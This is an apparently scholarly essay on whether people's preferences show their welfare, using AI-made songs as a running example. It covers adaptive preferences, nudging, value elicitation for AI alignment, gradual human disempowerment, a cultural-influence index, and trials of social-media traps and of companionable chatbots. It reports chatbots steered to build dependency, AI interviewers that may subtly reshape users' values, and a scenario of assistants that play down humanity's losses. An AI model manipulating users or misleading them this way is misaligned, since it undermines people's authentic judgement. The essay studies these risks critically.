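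This answers the charge of rigging. An equally neutral test of two songs would be easy to design, but two ways of life are harder to compare. Sobel had earlier pointed out that nobody could get an accurate impression of every possible first kiss, because any kiss after the first would not be a first kiss.

The informed self may also be too unlike the actual person. Railton thought that a person's good must be able to engage that person, and Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, quotes him as rejecting anything else as "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an ideal adviser can fail this requirement. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, the adviser must have emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. The person may then have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate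 pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist, because anyone able to appreciate completely different lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that no personality would be left to prefer one of them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, and suggests limiting the information to what the actual person can take in. This keeps the adviser recognisable, but it would leave out what Adorno thought people were missing, since he complained that they could no longer take it in. A version of the listener who had spent ten years in a brass band could compare the two lives, but the listener might not care what that person thinks. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that hypothetical selves can't settle what someone should value unless that person gives them that authority.

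### The fox and the grapes

More information may also fail to change an adaptive preference. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the term, used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He asked why the fox's loss of interest should show that it is no worse off without the grapes. Sen and Williams (1982) made a similar point about politics in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the collection they edited that includes Elster's essay. People under a very oppressive regime may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom, yet freedom may still be valuable for them.

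Elster objects to how the preference arose. The fox's wants change without its noticing, unlike those of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. Its change of mind also differs from learning, which tends to last. A fox that had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still refuse them if someone lowered the branch. Elster adds that if people know they are free not to do something, necessity can't have shaped their desire to do it.

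To judge the listener's taste, Elster would need to know which alternatives were available when it formed and whether the taste would last if any missing ones returned. A listener who has always had easy access to millions of human recordings seems to pass, but one who came to prefer headphones after the last local venue closed looks more like the fox, who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them.

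Adaptive preferences became a practical issue in development policy because very poor women sometimes say they are content with less food or schooling than the men around them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that governments shouldn't take such contentment at face value and should secure ten central capabilities for everyone, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. One of the ten covers experiencing and producing works of one's own choice, including music. Nussbaum would therefore want to know what the listener is able to do. If the listener has no time to learn an instrument and nobody to play with, she wouldn't treat their saying that they don't mind as decisive.

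Critics call such a list paternalist because it measures people's lives by someone else's idea of a good one. Nussbaum replies that the list covers opportunities that nobody has to use. A person who fasts, unlike one who is starving, could eat well but chooses not to. This is a good reply to the fear of coercion, but people can still ask who chose the ten items. Nussbaum says the list draws on years of discussion across cultures, remains open to revision, and has the support of people's informed desires. Alison Jaggar objected that Nussbaum seems to trust those desires when they agree with the list and to explain them away when they don't. Enoch had the same suspicion about improved desires in general.

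Serene Khader sees people with adaptive preferences as agents who make reasonable choices among poor options, rather than as defective choosers. She thinks the problem is that those choices don't lead to flourishing lives. For example, a woman who cares about her health may still eat last because she depends on a husband who expects her to. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader contrasts this approach with Nussbaum's, which in her view portrays women as mere victims of their cultures. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes the same division among theories. Some hold that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy, while others hold that acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives she has.

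In her 2011 book, Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and had better conditions. The listener's preference would qualify if their life is going badly in some basic way, bad conditions led them to the songs, and they would choose differently if they had something better. A lonely listener whose friends have all moved away might meet all three conditions. Even then, the songs may be the best thing available, and the remedy would be company. A healthy listener with good friends and bad taste doesn't meet the first condition, so most of what Adorno disliked about hit songs would be irrelevant under this definition.

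"Basic flourishing" is vague, and outsiders could stretch its meaning. But Khader's approach has an advantage over Marcuse's because it includes a prediction about what the person will do. If the listener gets the company and the spare time and still spends every evening with the app, that counts against the diagnosis.

### Better off by whose judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned considered judgement into a standard for policy in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, without banning any of them or making them much more expensive. For example, a cafeteria might put the fruit in front of the cake. The British economist Robert Sugden points out that Thaler and Sunstein promise to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", not by whoever designs the nudge. A music app also has to show something first, so it steers its listeners even if nobody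 intends it to.

The standard works well for a listener who has asked the app to stop at midnight and keeps overriding it. It is harder to apply to people who would be content with the result of more than one nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, separates this group from people who already have clear preferences and people with self-control problems. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, reproduces one of Sunstein's examples, in which Mary is happy with her default health plan, the cheap Bronze one, but in a parallel world is just as happy with a different default.

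Much musical taste may be like Mary's taste in insurance. If the app opens on AI songs, the listener grows fond of them and approves of the app, but the same could happen with human recordings. Sunstein accepts that the standard gives no single answer in such cases, and suggests asking directly about people's welfare or looking at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. As *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises it, Sugden replies that preferences which depend on the context can't show which context to adopt. And if the designer relies on welfare instead, the designer's own interests can influence the decision.

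Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise how behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent, with stable and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. Experiments show that choices vary with the context, but they don't show that such an agent exists. Someone who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, because even a perfect reasoner might find a nearby cake more tempting.

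If this criticism is right, there may be no fact to discover about what the listener *really* wants. It applies most strongly to people who have never formed a view, and less to a recovering alcoholic whose sober view of drink has stayed the same for ten years.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends a version of purification that needs no inner agent. He relies on whether a person's attitudes fit together, which he distinguishes from whether the person reasons well. A listener who firmly intends to be asleep by midnight and plays songs until two has attitudes that clash, whether or not there is an inner agent. But the clash shows only that something has to change, because the listener could restore consistency by giving up either the songs or the bedtime.

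*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences as they choose, and proposes a different standard for identifying bad choices. Any standard that doesn't come from the person's own preferences needs its own defence against the charge of paternalism.

### Asking people for their reasons

AI researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to say what an AI assistant should aim at. In 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* called informed preferences a partial solution, because they cover only changes of mind that come from learning something. Preferences can also drift, or change when people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to an addictive environment, and then the new preferences are no better informed than the old. An assistant that just served the user's current preferences might also shift them in undesirable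 ways.

The paper proposed that AI should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it leaves hard choices to the user. It pays attention to the values behind a request and lets those values change without manipulating them. A good record-shop assistant does much of this. But the paper conceded that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

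In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into what they call thick models of value, which record people's values together with the reasons and social practices that support them. Like Gabriel, they object that choices don't show why people make them, and that someone has to decide how to correct preferences when people lack information. Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could support giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

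Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they pay attention to when they choose a response, and filters out slogans and things that matter only as a means to something else. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one of the resulting values instead of another in that situation. The method combines these judgements into a graph to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

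A critic could learn more about the listener from an interview of this kind than from a play count. The listener might say that a good song suits the pace of a walk home, which an AI song can easily do. But the listener might also want songs to sing with a sister, and if the app makes different songs for each of them, they will have fewer in common. The listener could then recognise a loss without an outsider having to define it. *Who's in Charge?* uses a similar idea to define user disempowerment, that a person's judgements and actions can depart from their own authentic values.

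The 89% figure shows that participants approved of the procedure, but not that the winning values were wiser or that people still held them a month later. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few working examples.

### Who designs the reflection

These methods avoid the simplest kind of elitism, because nobody ranks Schubert above a hit song, but someone still decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love, responsibility and community from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions". By that rule, a listener's love of a song is given little weight until the listener can connect it to one of those values. People who are used to explaining themselves, often because of their education, will find this easier. Adorno called ordinary fans vague and inarticulate, and an interview that rewards articulate answers could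 unintentionally reproduce his judgement.

The abortion interviews raise a similar worry. Some participants first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflection, they talked about giving the girl chances to consult trusted mentors and to connect the choice with her own faith and conscience. Perhaps they had cared about this all along. But a believer might hold that obeying scripture is the value, and that the interview led participants to restate it in the language of counselling.

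Still, the test of considered judgement is easier to defend against the elitism charge than Adorno's critique was. The participants, rather than a panel of experts like Mill's, judge which values are wiser. The procedure is also public, so anyone who suspects that the questions favour educated people can write different ones and compare the results. Adorno's judgements depended on his own ear, so nobody could check them this way.

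AI-made culture makes the problem harder because it may also shape the reflection behind a person's judgement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's preferences can't show whether a system respected its users or shaped what they want. A system that shapes what people want could also shape their reasons for wanting it. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with a model, it is hard to tell what users would have said on their own from what they accepted when the model suggested it. Their leading example uses a language model as the interviewer, and they list the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

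The listener's judgement can still have value after AI has influenced it, but the songs and the interviewer might push it in the same direction. Researchers could test the interviewer's influence by asking similar listeners to reflect alone, with friends, or with AI interviewers given different instructions. If the verdicts changed with the interviewer, the interviewer would be partly responsible for them. Agreement would be reassuring, though less so if all the listeners had grown up on the same AI songs.

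Before using the app, a listener could also write down what would make them regret it, then read the note a year later. The earlier judgement is not automatically right, since people who once swore they would never like opera sometimes come to love it for good reasons. But a listener who has changed their mind should be able to say what they have heard or learned since writing the note.

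## The view that lost influence is the harm, whatever people enjoy

Suppose the listener rereads the note a year later, regrets nothing and keeps the AI songs. The songs then pass the test of considered judgement. Some critics would still say the listener has lost something if people in general now have less say over which songs exist and which ones spread, because they think lost influence is a harm in its own right. Their complaint isn't about the listener's state of mind, so they can grant that the listener's taste is good and the pleasure is real.

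### The contented slave and the kind master

Political philosophers often use the example of a contented slave to show that people can be satisfied without being free. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if being free meant being able to do whatever one wants, people could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Most people conclude that the definition is wrong. Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 essay on two concepts of liberty shaped the modern debate, compared getting rid of unsatisfied wants to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Philosophers who share his view say that people are free if nobody prevents them from doing what they *might* want to do. By that definition, a slave may be happy but is still not free.

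In Berlin's picture, a choice is free if all its doors are open. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will. A slave with a kind master may never meet a closed door, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit calls this relationship domination and defines freedom as its absence, or non-domination. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explains the Roman version of the idea as not having a "boss". His modern examples include an employer who can fire people at will.

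The company behind the listener's app could remove every human recording tomorrow, and if it keeps them only because they are currently profitable, the listener's access depends on its will. But the comparison with slavery exaggerates the company's power. Masters usually have almost complete control over their slaves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas a listener can cancel a subscription. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how much the powerful party would lose by interfering. A company that loses customers whenever it drops a popular singer dominates its listeners less than one without rivals.

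### A drift that nobody directs

Non-domination fits less well with the process that AI researchers worry about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues 2025, the longer January version) stresses that people could lose influence without anyone planning it, because companies, states and individuals follow their own incentives. For Pettit, only another agent's control makes a choice properly unfree. He finds it "quite implausible" that impersonal changes dominate people whenever people fail to take charge of them. That view would imply, for example, that people ought to regulate unplanned shifts in their language, as the Académie Française does for French.

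This is a serious problem for the critic, because much of culture changes as language does, without anyone directing it. Nobody dominated English speakers when "awful" stopped meaning awe-inspiring. If songs gradually lose their bridges because a thousand competing apps each found that listeners skip them, it is hard to say who is dominating the listeners.

Pettit allows that impersonal conditions can expose people to domination by others, as poverty exposes workers to their employers. If AI songs put most musicians out of work, listeners might come to depend on a few companies, which would be masters in his sense. This supports a complaint against particular companies. To object to cultural drift that no one directs, the critic also needs the premise that people together should be able to correct their culture when it goes wrong. Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mostly on this premise,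 so the example of the contented slave helps them less than it first seems to. It shows that contentment doesn't prove freedom, but not that a culture without a master makes anyone unfree.

### Flourishing at the margins

This view matters most for relative disempowerment, in which human culture thrives but becomes marginal, because there may be no other harm. Kulveit and colleagues imagine that AI makes most entertainment and teaching material, still for a human audience, while human artists work in niches or direct AI systems. Some artists may start to write for AI consumers, much as musicians now cater to recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself" but object that it would leave people far less able to steer culture.

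The paper's chapter on the economy is firmer, saying that even if nobody's quality of life fell, losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be "an enormous loss of human potential". The paper therefore treats losing influence over money as a harm in itself but losing influence over culture mainly as a source of danger, and it doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that people expect to control their own spending but have never expected to control the songs other people sing.

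Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work, digital media spread cultural knowledge more widely, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures are marginal within the modern states around them.

The comparison does show that a culture can produce more while influencing less, which a count of paintings or songs would miss. But these Indigenous cultures became marginal through conquest, the loss of land, and boarding schools that punished children for speaking their own languages. Much of a reader's sense that something terrible happened comes from those wrongs, and AI songs need not involve anything like them. Indigenous communities have also protested for generations, so these are not cases of contented people. The history is better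 evidence that influence protects people than that losing it is harmful in itself. Communities with more power might have kept their children out of those schools, though they most lacked political power.

### Choosing from a menu that no buyer sets

A defender of popular choice would say that listeners influence culture with every song they play. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary on the paper, extends this argument to a future in which AI produces nearly everything. It argues that as long as humans have much more money than AI systems, they will dominate demand and producers will have to follow it. It also predicts a natural correction, in which people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who choose culture that helps them flourish. The commentary doesn't present this as a conclusive argument.

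Listeners as a group can influence what gets made, because companies would stop making AI songs if everyone stopped playing them. But a single listener can only choose from what is on offer, and one person's choices among millions make no noticeable difference to what companies produce next. Nor can a listener ask for a weekly band in the local bar by skipping songs. Listeners may end up with a musical life that none of them would have picked. Refusing to take part may also become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI handles more of people's cultural and social life, doing without it will cut them off from others.

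Another difficulty is that the commentary expects wages to disappear and a small fraction of people to own the capital that brings in most income. Demand would still come from people, but mostly from the rich. The commentary accepts that this would concentrate power, but distinguishes that from everyone losing power. The distinction matters for the fate of humanity, but a listener without capital loses the same influence whether it goes to a billionaire or a machine.

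Copying people who flourish also works best when harm shows quickly, which it didn't with smoking.

### Less influence than when?

Cowen asked when humans were ever in control, which is a hard question for anyone who argues that they have lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people guide culture "to some extent", by making things and through education, criticism, moderation and the deliberate promotion of values. How much influence people have lost depends on which period is used for comparison. People with song generators have more say over what they listen to than radio audiences had, but less than villagers who had to sing if they wanted music.

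It also matters why people lose influence. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that the pressures that once favoured beneficial customs have already weakened, and that the resulting "cultural drift" could eventually do catastrophic harm. If Hanson is right, people could lose influence over the next twenty years partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

A critic can reply that influence never required control. Nobody designs the path that walkers wear across a lawn, but it would move if they walked somewhere else. Folk songs and slang are similar. On this account, people influence culture to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something different, and the critic predicts that AI will weaken this connection.

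But if responsiveness is all that matters, the listener's app may be an improvement. It reacts to a skipped song within seconds, faster than any village choir could. To explain what is missing, the critic has to say which kinds of wants culture should respond to. The app responds to what each person does from moment to moment, and may also be shaping those reactions. It may not respond at all when ten thousand listeners agree that they want more local musicians. The influence most at risk is therefore people's ability to deliberately ask for something together and get it. The critic can compare that ability before and after AI songs became common without assuming there was ever a golden age.

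### People who would rather not steer

Most people who put on a song after work don't want to direct how culture evolves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that humans are often selfish and incompetent, that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. In its view, what matters is whether the decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted.

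Telling contented listeners that they must keep shaping their culture sounds like paternalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Berlin feared people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants, because they can then bully the actual person in the name of that person's freedom. Critics make this kind of claim when they say that every listener secretly longs to take part in making culture.

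The critic needs to ask only that listeners remain able to take part, and can let them decide whether to do so. A citizen who never votes still has a vote. Pettit likewise treats being a free person as a status, which even people too timid to enjoy it can have. On this view, people may hand over decisions if they can take them back, as they can from an accountant. Mill, who opposed most paternalism, drew a similar line when he denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery.

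A listener who doesn't want to pay for influence they won't use is harder to answer. Keeping musicians in work might require a tax on AI songs, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI will often sacrifice value. The tax is paternalist if its purpose is to make the listener better off by giving them more influence. But suppose a neighbour wants a say in the town's musical life, which is possible only if the town keeps some working musicians. The tax is then for the neighbour's sake, like the taxes that pay for a park some residents never visit. Other taxpayers can still object that it is too high, but it is no longer paternalist. This justification requires enough such neighbours. If hardly anyone wants the influence, even on reflection, the critic has to appeal to what may happen later.

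### Influence as insurance

Kulveit and colleagues make that appeal themselves. They point out that people already fall for harmful ideologies and hyper-engaging content, and argue that harmful drift may speed up if people lose the means to keep such things in check. On this argument, people need influence in case culture turns harmful later, so a listener's present contentment is no objection.

Insurance has a price, so the argument depends on some rough arithmetic. Keeping influence is worth its cost, C, if

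p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that culture turns seriously harmful, r is how much people's influence raises the chance of reversing the harm, and H is the size of the harm. Suppose that p is 10%, and that influence raises the chance of reversal from 20% to 60%, so r is 0.4. It would then be worth giving up as much as 4% of H to keep it. If p were only 1%, the limit would be 0.4%. These figures are invented, but they show where people can disagree. A person who expects AI culture to be mostly harmless may reasonably refuse to pay much, while one who fears a permanent catastrophe may pay a lot even if it is unlikely.

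The value of r is not necessarily large either. People can use influence to make culture worse, as they did when they spread foot-binding. Kulveit and colleagues themselves doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to a misaligned culture.

The insurance argument also conflicts with Sahoo's claim that people can't recognize cultural disempowerment. Influence works as insurance only if people can notice the harm. If AI culture changed their standards so thoroughly that they welcomed whatever it did, they would never try to go back, however much influence they kept. So a critic who relies on the insurance argument has to accept that people will usually be able to recognize serious harm, at least after a while. That is reasonable, but it means their judgement also counts when they say that nothing is wrong.

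*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests waiting. Because the change would be gradual, people would understand the problem better once it had begun, and would have powerful AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible if harm appears while people can still act on it, but if they lose their influence first, waiting leaves them less able to respond. This could happen in the commentary's most pessimistic scenario, where people come to prefer AI assistants that play down what humanity is losing, and dismiss more truthful assistants as no more truthful than their own. The case for waiting also depends on how easily people could regain influence they had given up. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor the commentary has evidence that settles either question.

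### Putting a number on influence

No observation could refute the moral claim that people are worse off with less influence even if they never miss it. People test such claims against cases such as the contented slave, and against what they believe on reflection. But the claim that people *are* losing influence is factual and should be possible to check.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring culture by tracking what share of widely consumed content humans create, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how ideas pass from person to person as AI spreads. They also call for tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose and invent ideologies, and for monitoring of how deployed systems affect their users. They admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people.

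Sahoo combines four measures into a single index for each country or region, with each part scored from 0 to 1:

- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to culture made mainly by humans. Some kinds of culture can count for more than others, so a community with a strong oral tradition might give extra weight to the spoken word.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to promote that a human meaningfully oversees, with larger channels counting for more. The human must have the authority to overrule the algorithm and must actually do so at some minimum rate.
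- Participation is the time people spend interacting with one another, divided by all the time they spend interacting with people or AI.
- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with the variety of human-made culture in the same place. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure that is higher when output is spread more evenly over more categories, and it can't exceed 1.

The index is a weighted average of these scores. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to choose the weights, since experts who chose them would be imposing their own view of what matters. With equal weights, it might change like this:

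| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Selection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Participation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Diversity | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Index | 0.725 | 0.625 |

The first index is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.725. Production could fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if, for example, music and film count equally, AI's share of the time people spend on music rises from 30% to 90%, and its share for film rises from 10% to 30%. The index would then drop by 0.1, or about 14%. It would drop by the same amount even if everyone had chosen the change, understood it and still endorsed it a year later.

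The index ignores contentment, as a critic who thinks lost influence is the harm would want. But it mostly records whether humans are *involved* in culture, which is different from having influence over it. For American radio in 1940, the first three scores would all be 1, because humans wrote the songs, humans chose which to broadcast, and nobody chatted with a machine. The fourth would have no value, because there was no AI-made culture to compare. The culture industry that Adorno attacked for leaving its audience powerless would therefore get the highest score on every measure that applies.

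The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a town votes to have AI write the songs for its summer festival, chooses their subjects and rejects the ones people dislike. Those songs would count as AI-made and lower the production score, even though the townspeople had far more say over them than radio audiences had over hit songs.

The diversity score can even rise when a community's own culture shrinks. If human music is spread evenly over four traditions, its entropy is 2 bits. AI music spread evenly over two of them has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0.5. If the other two human traditions then die out, the score rises to 1, although the AI music hasn't changed. Sahoo notices this and says the assemblies would have to reset the baseline.

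An average can also hide a fall in one of its scores. If selection rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while production fell to 0.4, the index would stay at 0.725. Sahoo would therefore have regulators track each score separately. If any score fell by more than a set amount within twelve months, regulators would have to hold a review, and the companies responsible would have to justify themselves. This is a reasonable way to flag possible harm, provided nobody treats a falling score as proof of it.

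A better measure would be whether organized public demand still changes what companies make and promote. Researchers could collect cases in which listeners jointly asked for something specific, such as a way to filter out AI songs or a guaranteed place for local bands, and record how often they got it and how long it took. Since a company may have been planning the change anyway, researchers could compare these results with similar services where nobody had asked.

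Researchers would learn little from requests that companies were happy to grant, because a kind master also grants requests. They would learn more from cases in which the change cost the company money and it resisted. They should also record what made the company give way, such as a law, a boycott or a rival service, and whether it could later reverse the decision without anyone's agreement. If campaigns for such changes succeeded as often after AI came to make most songs as they had before, that would be good evidence that people had kept this kind of influence, even if humans wrote few of the songs.

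## Experiments on whether choosing and liking show what people want

A listener who refuses to give up AI songs might still prefer to live in a town where nobody had them, but the tracks they skip can't show that preference. A group of economists found a way to ask about both preferences and tried it on students who use TikTok and Instagram.

### Paying to be rid of an app one uses

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account on one of the apps for four weeks. They used a series of yes-or-no offers to find the lowest payment each student would accept. A computer would then draw an amount at random. If it was higher than the student's figure, a student selected for the study would deactivate the account and receive the computer's amount.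 If it was lower, the student would keep the account and receive nothing. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating couldn't raise the payment and could make them miss an offer they would have been glad to take.

The researchers asked users about three situations, and asked non-users only about the last one. The average answers were:

| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
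|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving when the researchers had asked the other students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay to switch the app off for all participating students, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| What non-users would pay to switch it off for the others | $65 | $39 |

TikTok users wanted $55 to give the app up, yet would have paid $24 to get rid of it for everyone. These answers are consistent, as the case of a student with the average valuations shows. Her starting position, when nobody at her university uses TikTok, counts as zero. As other students join, being without the app gets steadily worse for her because she misses more of their jokes and news. Once most of them use it, she is $79 worse off than at the start if she stays off, and $24 worse off if she joins. She therefore joins and would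 want the $55 difference to leave again, but she would still pay $24 for nobody at her university to use it.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a free app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what the person gets from staying off it. The starting point, when nobody uses it, is u(0, 0) = 0. The person is in a trap if

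u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < u(0, 0)

For the average TikTok user, −24 is better than −79 but worse than 0. The usual revealed-preference argument is based only on the first comparison. By that reasoning, the student's choice to use the app proves that she gains from it, even though the option she would have liked best disappeared when the other students joined.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports why people said they stayed on an app they wished they could switch off. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends. Students would have wanted a substantial payment to have those apps switched off for everyone, and only 5% said they would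 prefer a world without them. General resentment of phones or technology companies therefore doesn't explain the TikTok result.

Students still wanted to be paid $39 on average to leave TikTok once the others had gone, which suggests that they didn't use it only because everyone else did. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few with access. If so, a pact to quit together would probably fail because each member would be tempted back, and students who wanted to escape would need a rule that bound all of them.

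One weakness of the experiment is that no campus-wide deactivation ever took place. The researchers had told students they would carry one out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never came close. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app's existence more highly. The participants were also self-selected. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users surveyed agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

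The answers also depend on the question. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for a shared month off, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for the month off, while 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid $10 to accept the shared month off, so the negative average came from a minority with strong feelings. The evidence for a trap is therefore fairly good for TikTok and weaker for Instagram. It comes from American students, most of them women.

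The result should still worry anyone who infers from a product's popularity that its users are glad it exists. It doesn't show that the students disliked the videos, since some gave entertainment as their reason for staying. The students recognised the problem themselves, without a critic of superior taste to point it out, once somebody asked about the campus as well as the individual. This counts against Sahoo's claim that people can't notice such losses even in principle.

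AI songs made for one person may be more like a navigation app than like TikTok, because nobody misses out by not hearing a song made only for a stranger. But if friends who used to talk about the same records switch to personal songs one by one, the last one has nobody left to discuss records with and may as well switch too. They might then all choose the app while preferring that none of them had it. Researchers could test this by asking each friend how much money they would want for giving up the app alone, and how much if the whole circle gave it up.

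### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play the machines while enjoying them less and less. If this happens with culture, how often people return to something is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a split in two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how companionable it was with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the chatbot joke, talk about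 feelings and show interest in the user, and subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths and a topic, either their personal life or British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After each session, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. The companionable versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the companionable versions fell by about 0.17 points a session as people tired of them, while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19 points a session. So slightly more than half of the change came from people learning to like the cold versions, which had seemed unappealing at first. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two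 kinds and stayed steady throughout.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with companionable chatbots scored 6 points higher. The score rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the companionable ones, even though people felt less and less understood. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a trial with a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

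This fits the idea that wanting can grow while liking fades, but part of it has a more ordinary explanation. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Many people are also sad at the end of a holiday that had begun to bore them.

The results for individuals are less dramatic than the averages suggest. Both liking and wanting rose in 45% of participants, as they would in a friendship that was going well. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a companionable chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Most of the people who showed it would therefore probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The estimate rose to one more in every 11 when people who discussed their personal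 lives with a companionable chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

Talking to a companionable chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, had no measurable effect on people's lives. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, and questions about loneliness and social contact into another. The difference between companionable and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations on the first and 0.04 on the second, and the margins of error exclude a benefit of much more than 0.1 on either. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a companionable chatbot, but this effect also shrank over the month.

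This is a failure by the users' own standard if they talked to the chatbot to feel less lonely, but only a weak criticism if they just wanted a pleasant ten minutes. A month of good comedy might also leave scores on these questionnaires unchanged, and few people would conclude that the laughter was worthless. The trial also found no general harm from companionable chatbots. The one worrying difference was that people who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

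The trial is more troubling for Hayek's view that no single producer can determine what a person wants. After the researchers adjusted for what people wanted at the start, those who had spent the month with companionable chatbots reported about 6 points out of 100 more desire for future AI companionship. They also saw the chatbot as more like a friend and became slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A single conversation changed neither the desire nor the belief a month later. Velez and colleagues tested a covert chatbot that barely changed people's views on an economic policy in eight weeks, so it may be easier for a product to create a taste for itself than to change an opinion about something else. Six points is a modest shift, though, and the researchers measured what people said they wanted, not what they went on to do.

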